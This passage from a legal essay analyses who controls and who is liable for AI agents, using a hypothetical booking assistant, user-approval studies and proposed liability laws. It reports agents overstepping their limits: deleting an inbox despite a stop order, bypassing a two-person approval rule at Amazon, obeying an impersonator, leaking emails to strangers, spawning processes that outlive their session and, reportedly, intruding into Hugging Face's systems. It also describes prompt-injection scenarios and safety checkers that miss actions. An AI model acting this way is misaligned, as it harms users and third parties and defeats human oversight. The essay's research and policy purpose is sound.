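The table shows who controls each layer of the consultant's booking assistant, which runs on the travel firm's server and uses another company's model. Standing instructions, such as a rule to prefer refundable fares, are the text that the firm's program sends to the model with every request.

| Layer | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who can stop or withdraw it |
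|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider; the travel firm can switch to another model |
| Standing instructions | Travel firm; model provider, as they arrive with each request | Travel firm | Travel firm |
| Tools and permissions | Travel firm; the consultant sees what it asks her to connect | Travel firm; the consultant, where the product gives her a choice | Travel firm; the consultant, by disconnecting an account |
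| Credentials (passwords, tokens, card details) | Consultant and travel firm | Consultant | Consultant, and the bank or storage company behind the account |
| The task | All three | Consultant | Consultant, if the stop function works; travel firm |
| Stop function | The consultant sees a button; the travel firm sees whether the program has ended | Travel firm | The travel firm can end the program; the model provider can refuse further requests |

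The consultant controls the task and the credentials, but very little of what happens next. Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that users cannot observe or modify the weights, standing instructions, tools, safety filters or surrounding program.

How much control users have depends on the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the choices that different AI agents offer. Some only let the user allow or deny an action, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users write rules about which actions may run, which need approval and which the program must block. A user who installs an AI agent on her own computer controls every layer except the model's weights, and she controls those too if she downloads the model.

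A user's control also depends on how a confirmation step is enforced. According to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of add-on instruction files for AI agents, the program around the model enforces some of these steps, but others exist only as instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose AI agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting", and carried on when she told it to stop. She had the right to control the agent, but her instruction gave her no actual control because no program enforced it.

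### How closely users check what they approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge.

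To test attention directly, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

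Yan's experiment is closer to the consultant's situation. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and an airport trip. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group did worse, with about 60% of the excessive actions going ahead. Its members had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Yan did not assign all of them at random, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the basic finding. People reported feeling in control whichever system they used.

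Some of these approvals may have been real choices. Of the 34 people who decided on each action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. In agency law, someone who knowingly approves the pass has authorised the purchase, even if she never asked for it. This applies less clearly to someone who clicked "allow" without reading.

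Independent evidence from programmers supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving AI agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used the agents.

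These are self-reports from volunteers, so they show what developers say they do. Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. That is a problem for schemes like Yao's, which need a log to decide who was responsible for a harmful step.

Even an attentive user may not understand what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. A court that treats the user's click as control over the result should therefore consider what information the screen showed her.

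### How often users let agents run, and how often they interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions to study how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

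Anthropic interprets this as a change in method: beginners approve each step, while experienced users watch and intervene when something goes wrong. The data fit that explanation but don't prove it, because experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product made beginners approve actions by default. The figures also don't show how many people were watching during the turns they left alone, or whether interruptions came in time to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

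The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so there was often little time to intervene. The 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by a separate group at Stanford, found fairly similar behaviour in almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, and language models classified most of the data, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users. The study is an independent check on Anthropic's account, but it mostly concerns the same product, since about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

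The high rate of pushback shows that these users exercise a good deal of control, but mostly after the agent has acted. This often works for code, because a programmer can throw away a bad draft. In the Stanford data, only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in the finished work. The consultant can't discard an email that a client has already read, and she may not be able to cancel a hotel room.

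In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, instead of the user approving riskier actions, a program checks them and blocks those that look destructive or outside what the user wanted. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Users can still choose another mode.

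The change may well make the product safer, since the checker caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. But in the earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted, and said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Auto mode also moves control from the user to the company. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the checker's rules, and the user can adjust only some of the rules, such as which outside services to trust. The program sets aside a user's own rules if they are broad enough to let any code run. When a harmful action gets through, the company's software, rather than the user, has usually approved it. Under the rules on employees and contractors, that makes the company look much more like the party directing how the work is done.

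The premise of agency law still holds, because it requires only a right to control. But a court deciding whether a user was careless should not assume that someone who could have stopped an action had a realistic chance of noticing it.

### Owners and strangers in *Agents of Chaos*

The usage figures provide little evidence of whether an AI agent obeys the person in charge when other people also give it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six agents. Each ran on its own virtual machine and could use email, a chat service, stored files and a command line. The agents used the program OpenClaw with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

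Each AI agent had an owner who had set it up and had administrative control over it, so the owner was both user and deployer. Everyone else counted as a stranger because they had no authority over the agent, though many worked in the same laboratory.

The agents carried out most of the strangers' requests unless they looked obviously harmful. One stranger claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, then the full text of nine. Cheong and colleagues cite this disclosure. Another agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email, but revealed it when he asked for the whole email.

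A stranger also caused an owner's agent to lose its email access. She had sent the agent a made-up password and asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email account. She approved this twice, and the agent wiped its own email setup. The owner had to reinstall the system, and the message was still in his online mailbox.

Owners could sometimes take back control easily. One researcher pressed an agent for more than an hour to leave the chat server, and it agreed to go, but it stayed when its owner told it that the server was its own. This depended on the agent recognising its owner. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's, the agent rejected the claim in a channel where it had already dealt with him. In a new private channel it accepted the name and followed his instructions to delete its own files and hand over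 administrative access.

Some tasks also kept running after the conversation that started them had ended. When a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, the agent started two background programs with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. The same agent and another were told to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. If the booking assistant had started such a program in version (b), closing the chat window would probably not have stopped the requests to the hotel.

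The agents resisted several other attempts, refusing to forge the sender of an email, alter stored messages or spread instructions hidden in coded text or images. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist, so their results can't show how often such failures happen. They also used an early version of OpenClaw that had frequent faults, and gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line. More restricted products with newer models may do better.

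Bailment depends on possession, and the owners could not exclude others from control of their agents. The owners had every technical power over the agents, but anyone who could send a message had some power too. An owner can reduce other people's power by limiting who may write to the agent and what it can do for them. The owner's choice of settings therefore matters in negligence, because the laboratory could have withheld the command line from the start.

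Agency law can more easily handle cases where a stranger manipulates an AI agent. A shop assistant who is tricked into handing the till to a stranger is still the shop's employee. If courts treated AI agents like employees, an owner would not escape liability to others merely because a stranger had talked the agent into something. The owner might have a claim against the stranger, but would have to find him first.

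### What deployers and providers can see and stop

Deployers have the widest control in the table, and there is some evidence that they use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of the systems, the agent ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and in 74%, people did most of the evaluation. These businesses supervised their agents much more closely than the programmers who let Claude Code run for 45 minutes.

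Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, also found that the deployer's choices matter a great deal. They analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that what a person could see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did between the times a person was involved. The same model doing the same job could therefore fail in different ways in different products. Public databases tend to record failures that attracted attention, so the study can't show which settings are safest overall.

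One of their examples shows how a deployer can lose control through the credentials layer. An engineer at Amazon assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's high level of access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used Kiro. Amazon had a confirmation step, but gave the agent enough access to bypass it.

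This supports treating the deployer's server as the premises, since the deployer can usually inspect it and close off dangerous areas.

Model providers see a lot of text but often lack the context to interpret it. Anthropic's study of autonomy included 998,481 actions by AI agents that other businesses had built on its models. Anthropic could examine each action and the conversation around it, but it could not reliably link separate requests into a single session. It also could not tell whether a financial trade was real or a test, or whether someone reviewed the result afterwards.

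By its estimate, a person was involved in some way in 73% of those actions, and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Involvement fell as tasks grew more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. A provider in this position can withdraw a model or block an obviously dangerous request, but it cannot easily notice that a booking assistant has spent $9,000 when its user allowed $1,500.

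Providers can still affect an agent in ways its owner can't see. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" when its owner asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute these errors to the provider, and the owner could read all the agent's instruction files without finding the cause.

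Providers' control over their AI agents also has limits. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems.

### When a contract puts responsibility on the user

A contract can make the user pay for a failure without giving her any more power to prevent it. Most of the cloud storage contracts that D'Onfro studied disclaimed all liability for lost data. If the travel firm's terms made the consultant responsible for everything the assistant did through her accounts, she would be responsible for failures caused by the firm's standing instructions and choice of tools, which she doesn't control, as well as by the task and credentials, which she does. The terms might protect the firm from her claim, but they would not bind the hotel or her client.

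A company can also change how much control its customers have after they sign up. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default. Users who had deliberately chosen a setting kept it, but those who had never chosen one went from approving actions to relying on the company's checker. For these users, a contract term that held them responsible because they approved each step would no longer be accurate.

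A company that has measured how rarely people catch a dangerous command will find it hard to argue that a permission request alone was enough protection. In negligence, a defendant has to guard against mistakes it can foresee other people making, and after Anthropic's experiment, careless approval is clearly one of them. Companies often answer that they told users to be careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a user who ignores such clear advice may be partly at fault.

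## Dividing a loss when several parties each had some control

In version (e), hidden text tricked the booking assistant into sending a client's file to a stranger, and the client lost $30,000. If a court found the consultant, the travel firm and the model provider all negligent, it would have to decide how much each should pay, and who should bear the unpaid share if one of them has no money.

### How courts set the shares

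Most American states use comparative fault, under which a judge or jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the responsibility. An injured person who was partly to blame recovers less, and in many states recovers nothing if they were mostly to blame. The client did nothing wrong, so only the defendants' percentages matter.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a party's share of the fault depends on how risky its conduct was, including whether it knew of the danger, and on how strongly that conduct contributed to the harm. Control affects both factors but does not determine the share by itself. A model provider that takes reasonable care has no share of the fault even if it controls every detail of its model, while a user may have some because of one careless choice.

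Shares follow control more closely when none of the parties dividing the loss was personally at fault. In *Viasystems*, the flooded factory case, the two firms were liable only because the fitter's mate had been negligent. The Court of Appeal made them split the loss equally because both had been entitled to stop him.

Suppose a jury finds the consultant 10% at fault, the travel firm 60% and the model provider 30%. Their shares of the $30,000 are $3,000, $18,000 and $9,000. By then the travel firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

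### Who bears the missing $18,000

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The client collects $3,000 from the consultant and $9,000 from the provider, and bears the remaining $18,000.

Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $30,000 from any one defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. If the provider pays the client, it can recover $3,000 from the consultant but nothing from the travel firm. If the consultant pays, she can recover $9,000 from the provider and bears the remaining $21,000, seven times her share.

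Some states avoid that result by dividing an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The consultant was 10% at fault and the provider was 30% at fault, so she covers a quarter of the missing $18,000 and the provider covers three quarters. In total, she pays $7,500 and the provider pays $22,500.

| Rule | Client recovers | Consultant bears | Provider bears |
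|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from the provider | $30,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from the consultant | $30,000 | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |

Many states mix these rules. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses like the client's. New Jersey applies it only to a defendant at least 60% at fault. In version (e) only the insolvent travel firm meets that threshold, so the client would recover $12,000. Such a threshold protects people who were only slightly to blame, but the victim loses out when the party most to blame has no money. That could happen often with AI agents, because a start-up with few assets can build one on a large company's model and choose all its tools and permissions.

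In some states a jury can also assign a percentage of fault to the stranger who hid the text, even if nobody can find him. If he received 40% and the others split the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before, the client would recover only $7,200 under several-only liability. Under the Restatement, however, a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against a particular crime also owes the criminal's share. If the provider's fault was failing to guard against prompt injection, it would owe 58% of the loss, or $17,400.

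Indemnity moves a whole loss from one party to another. A shop that has to compensate a customer for a defective kettle can usually recover everything from the manufacturer. Companies also create indemnities by contract. If the travel firm were still solvent and its terms made the consultant cover claims arising from her account, she could have to pay its $18,000 as well as her own $3,000. The travel firm may have given the provider a similar indemnity, but the firm's insolvency would make it worth very little.

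If the consultant promised the client that she would keep the file confidential, she may owe the full $30,000 for breaking that contract, whatever percentage of fault a jury assigns her for negligence.

### Control under the EU's product rules

Legislatures can also decide in advance who counts as having control. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for some kinds of harm from defective products. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the directive came into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date.

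Article 4 of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024) counts software as a product. The recitals, which explain the articles, extend this to software used over the internet. The travel firm would therefore be the manufacturer of the booking assistant, and the model provider would probably be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, an injured person could claim from either company under Article 8, and the two would be jointly and severally liable under Article 12.

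Manufacturers have traditionally been able to escape liability by proving that a product was sound when they put it on the market. This makes sense for a kettle, which the maker no longer controls once it is sold. Article 11 keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. It also has control over components that it authorises others to add.

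This definition depends on what the company can do, so a company can't escape liability by no longer watching its AI agent. A company that runs an agent on its own server can always change the agent, so it stays in control. It could give up control by handing over a copy that it can't update. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead.

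Several other provisions would help someone suing over an AI agent:

- A manufacturer remains liable for unexpected behaviour if it designed a product capable of developing it, according to the recitals.
- Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. A company would therefore struggle to rely on a user's fiftieth approval of the day.
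- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so (Articles 9 and 10).
- A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability (Article 13), so the stranger's share would not matter.
- A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract (Article 15).

A manufacturer can still avoid liability if scientific knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was within its control, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak in a claim over prompt injection, which is already well known.

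The directive's main weakness for AI agents is that Article 6 covers few kinds of loss. Individuals can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they used it only for work. They can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data, but not data they used professionally. The recitals exclude purely financial loss and infringements of privacy, and treat data leaks as a matter for data protection law.

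None of the five versions of the conference trip would qualify. In (a) the deleted folder held work files, and in (b) the flooded booking system belonged to a business. The $9,000 package in (c) is a financial loss, the accusation in (d) damages a reputation, and the file in (e) leaked but was not destroyed. A holidaymaker whose assistant deleted the only copy of her family photographs would have a claim. It would cover only financial loss, such as the cost of recovering the photographs, unless national law also compensated her distress.

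The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as part of renewed calls for legislation.

### The person in a self-driving car

British law on self-driving vehicles moves responsibility away from the person with the least control. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in an authorised vehicle that is driving itself who could take control but has not. Under section 47, that person commits no offence if the vehicle drives illegally, for example by running a red light. They can still commit offences that do not concern the driving itself, such as being drunk in charge of the vehicle.

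The protection ends if the vehicle asks the person to take over and the set period for doing so runs out. It also does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027.

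The 2024 Act concerns criminal offences, so it does not determine who compensates a pedestrian. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim promptly, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Interface recommends a similar insurance scheme for AI agents.

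Insurance would solve the client's problem in version (e) better than shifting liability between the parties. If the travel firm had to carry insurance for such losses, the insurer would pay the client $30,000 and could recover a total of $12,000 from the consultant and the provider. The insurer would bear the insolvent firm's $18,000 itself, having collected premiums for that risk.

The rule about the person in the vehicle is harder to copy for AI agents. A car is either driving itself or not, and the government decides beforehand which cars may do so and which company is responsible for each. A user shares control of an AI agent throughout the task, because she writes the instruction, connects the accounts and may approve some steps. No regulator certifies that a booking assistant can safely work alone, so a law protecting users would also protect someone who gave an untested agent access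 to everything she had.

### Whether negligence is enough

The rules on shares matter only once somebody is liable, and American lawyers disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence, which requires that proof, and argues that it is flexible enough for models that do many different jobs. Negligence also takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Ramakrishnan would still have courts extend it in two ways.

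Negligence law often excludes financial and emotional harm, but a developer's duty of care should extend to such harm when a model causes it by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would help a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, recover the cost of its investigation. It might not help the client in version (e), because a clerk who is tricked into posting a file to a stranger has been careless but is not a serious wrongdoer.

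The other extension would make carelessness easier to prove. In product liability, a driver whose new car loses its brakes on the way home does not have to identify the faulty part, because new brakes do not normally fail. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to negligence. If a model did something resembling an intentional wrong or clearly fell short of the safety people could expect, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken enough care. The client could use this rule, since people can reasonably expect an assistant not to email private files to strangers.

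Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also thinks today's law needs adjustment rather than replacement. American product liability law holds makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked part, but courts usually judge a design by whether the maker could reasonably have made it safer, which is close to a negligence test. Most AI errors come from training, so courts would probably treat them as design defects. Herbosch would treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect and make the developer strictly liable. A user who knew about an agent's risks and used it recklessly would be liable in negligence.

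Herbosch also suggests applying a rule from medical cases when victims cannot prove what caused their loss. If a doctor's mistake deprived a patient of a 70% chance of recovery, some courts award 70% of the full damages. By the same rule, if proper safeguards would have had a 70% chance of stopping the prompt injection, the client could recover $21,000 of the $30,000. This would be fairer than giving the client everything or nothing depending on whether the chance was slightly above or below half.

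Despite its title, Herbosch's December 2025 article accepts a good deal of strict liability and leaves open more fundamental reform if AI keeps advancing rapidly. It appeared before AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments.

The argument for strict liability starts from risks that reasonable care cannot remove. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if AI companies and users take reasonable care and strangers are still in danger. Suppose a travel firm takes every sensible precaution, but one task in 100,000 still leaks a file and causes a $30,000 loss. The average loss is 30 cents a task. Under negligence the firm owes nothing, so the people whose files leak bear the loss. If the firm were strictly liable, it would pay and could add 30 cents to its price, and customers who did not think the task was worth the extra money would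 stop using the assistant. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues more broadly that strict liability would move risk from society to companies that hope for vast revenues.

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer that pays for all the harm it causes, but receives only part of the benefit, may do too little. Herbosch gives the example of self-driving cars, whose early use produces improvements that prevent accidents years later. The objection is serious for medical research tools but weaker for a booking assistant, because most of the assistant's benefit goes to the customer who pays for it.

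Ramakrishnan argues that under both negligence and strict liability, developers who fear lawsuits have less reason to investigate dangers and report what they find, yet society depends on them to do both. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions by reviewing its own test runs, and a company worried mainly about damages might not have looked. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or independent experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs, in addition to liability afterwards.

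Strict liability would also do little for the client if it applied only to the travel firm, which has no money. Even though every defendant in version (e) was negligent, the client recovers $18,000 more under joint and several liability than under several-only liability. A model product liability bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, would allow joint and several liability along the chain of companies. It would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

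A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make those developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by declaring their work abnormally dangerous. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. The bill would not help in version (e), because a leaked client file is not catastrophic harm.

### Where American proposals stand

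According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules when he told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law.

That approach works only if existing law makes somebody liable. Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor whom Stanciuc also quotes, warned that current law might hold nobody liable even if an AI agent did something that would be a crime for a person. The administration has also gone beyond lawsuits. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm. It has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according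 to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Congress has several liability proposals before it, and none is law. They differ mainly on whether a careful developer should have to pay.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want both developers and the people who operate AI agents to face criminal and civil liability for hacking by the agents. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as placing reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which resembles a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, who would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

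The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, unless the deployer was liable for its own actions. This would protect a shop that merely resold an AI agent. The travel firm would have less protection because it chose the settings that let the file leak. It may also count as a developer, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies a covered product.

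Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the opposite in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), her bill would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what the models were meant to do.

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), released on 19 November, outlined a bill that combined safety rules with civil penalties and left states free to adopt stronger protections. California could therefore keep its ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. By early December the sponsors had a discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of three major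 bills on advanced AI. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

If Congress passed the draft in that form, the client in version (e) could probably claim from the model provider without proving it had been careless, because nobody at the provider intended the assistant to send the file. The provider would then pay for a leak caused mostly by the travel firm's settings, and could recover nothing from the insolvent firm. Providers would have a strong reason to check the safeguards and insurance of business customers before supplying them, and some might decide small firms were too risky to supply.

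## Designing oversight so that duty follows usable control

A model provider checking a travel firm's safeguards, or a court deciding whether the firm was careless, needs to know which safeguards to look for. Bailment, agency law, premises liability and the rules on keepers each suggest some. None of these doctrines fits an AI agent exactly, but each attaches a duty to a particular kind of control, and a designer can make sure whoever has the duty also has that control.

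### Custody: credentials that run out

A bailee may use goods only as the owner allowed and must then give them back. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a credential that gives access only to what the task requires and stops working when the task ends. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a set time or session, that the AI agent cannot pass on, and that are never wider than those of the person who granted them.

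These limits work best when the software that guards the files enforces them, because a model may misread or ignore an instruction. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting users state permissions in ordinary language. A user might write that the AI agent can edit anything about one project except its financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal list of folders, the user checks the list, and conventional software enforces it. A stranger who later tricks the AI agent still cannot get it into the financial folders. The translation is the weak point, since the model may leave a folder off the list and the user may not notice.

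Never giving the AI agent the password is safer still. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes systems in which a separate program keeps the credentials, compares each request with what the user approved, and carries out only the matching operation. If PocketOS had kept its token in such a system, the coding agent could not have taken it from a stray file.

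AI agents also hand work to other agents, as a furrier hands a coat to a cleaner. Some tokens use cryptography to ensure that each handover can only narrow the permissions. But *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain trace the authority back to a human.

Cancelling a credential does not undo everything either. As Zhou and Zhang point out, a second AI agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan, and copied data remains after access to the original ends. The owner therefore also needs a backup. Unlike PocketOS's, it must be stored somewhere the AI agent's credential cannot access.

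### Authority: limits the seller can see

The consultant's $1,500 limit gave her little protection because the seller never saw it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes newer payment systems that could change this. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's authorisation is a signed digital mandate containing a hash of the transaction. The hash is a short code computed from the transaction's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone alters them.

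South and colleagues argue that sellers who can verify authority have less need to rely on appearances. A seller that had read the limit could hardly claim that the agent had apparent authority to place a $9,000 order.

A mandate might help her even if a court treated the assistant as her tool. Under the UETA, the American statute on electronic transactions, if two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A seller that agreed to check mandates and didn't might lose the sale. But a mandate without a limit would leave her worse off, because the seller could point to her signature.

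A spending cap has to cover the total as well as each purchase. Suppose two parts of the assistant each try to spend $1,000 at the same moment. Each check shows $1,500 available, so both purchases go through and the consultant has spent $2,000. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money before issuing permission to buy, so that only $500 is left for the second request and it fails. Each permission also works only once.

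IMDA describes how the company Terminal 3 applies similar limits to its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the AI agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. The agent receives reference codes instead of names and bank details, and secure hardware blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. This is the company's own account, but it shows how written authorization can also be enforced as a technical limit.

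A cap on payments does not stop an agent from making promises. Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent committed him to the Davos sponsorship by text message. An agent must therefore ask for confirmation before any legally significant act, including accepting terms, publishing a claim about somebody or disclosing private information. The request should state the seller, the price and the cancellation terms, and the approval should lapse if any of them changes.

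### Occupation: inspecting what comes in

Someone who occupies premises has to look for dangers that visitors cannot see. For a deployer, these are mostly in the tools it connects and the text its AI agent reads. A tool can change after the deployer has checked it. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme in which suppliers sign each version of a tool's definition so that a program can detect a substitution.

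Text is harder to inspect, because a malicious instruction can look like an ordinary hotel review. The deployer can instead restrict what outside text can make the assistant do. A review may influence which hotel the assistant chooses, but it cannot authorize the assistant to send a file. In a method called information-flow control, the program labels data by source and sensitivity, and the labels stay with the data as the assistant works. The method depends on accurate labels. If the assistant copied a paragraph from a client's file into an email, the paragraph would keep its "private" label, and the program would block the email.

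AI agents could also identify themselves to the websites they enter. Under South and colleagues' proposal, the user signs in with an identity service, as people do when they use one account to log in to other sites, and registers the AI agent there. The AI agent carries one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the AI agent, and a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the two and sets out the permissions and expiry date. A website can check all three before letting the AI agent in.

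This would have removed Amazon's complaint that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser, but not the dispute over whether Amazon could block it. A site that can recognise AI agents can also block them, so deployers have a commercial reason to stay anonymous. Users lose some privacy, because the identity service can track which sites their AI agents visit. A legal duty to identify AI agents would therefore be easier to defend if the law also limited when a site could refuse them.

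### Keeping a risky thing: a stop that works

A keeper has to be able to restrain the thing it keeps. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. An immediate halt is not always safe, because an assistant that stops halfway through a booking may leave a traveller with a non-refundable flight and no hotel.

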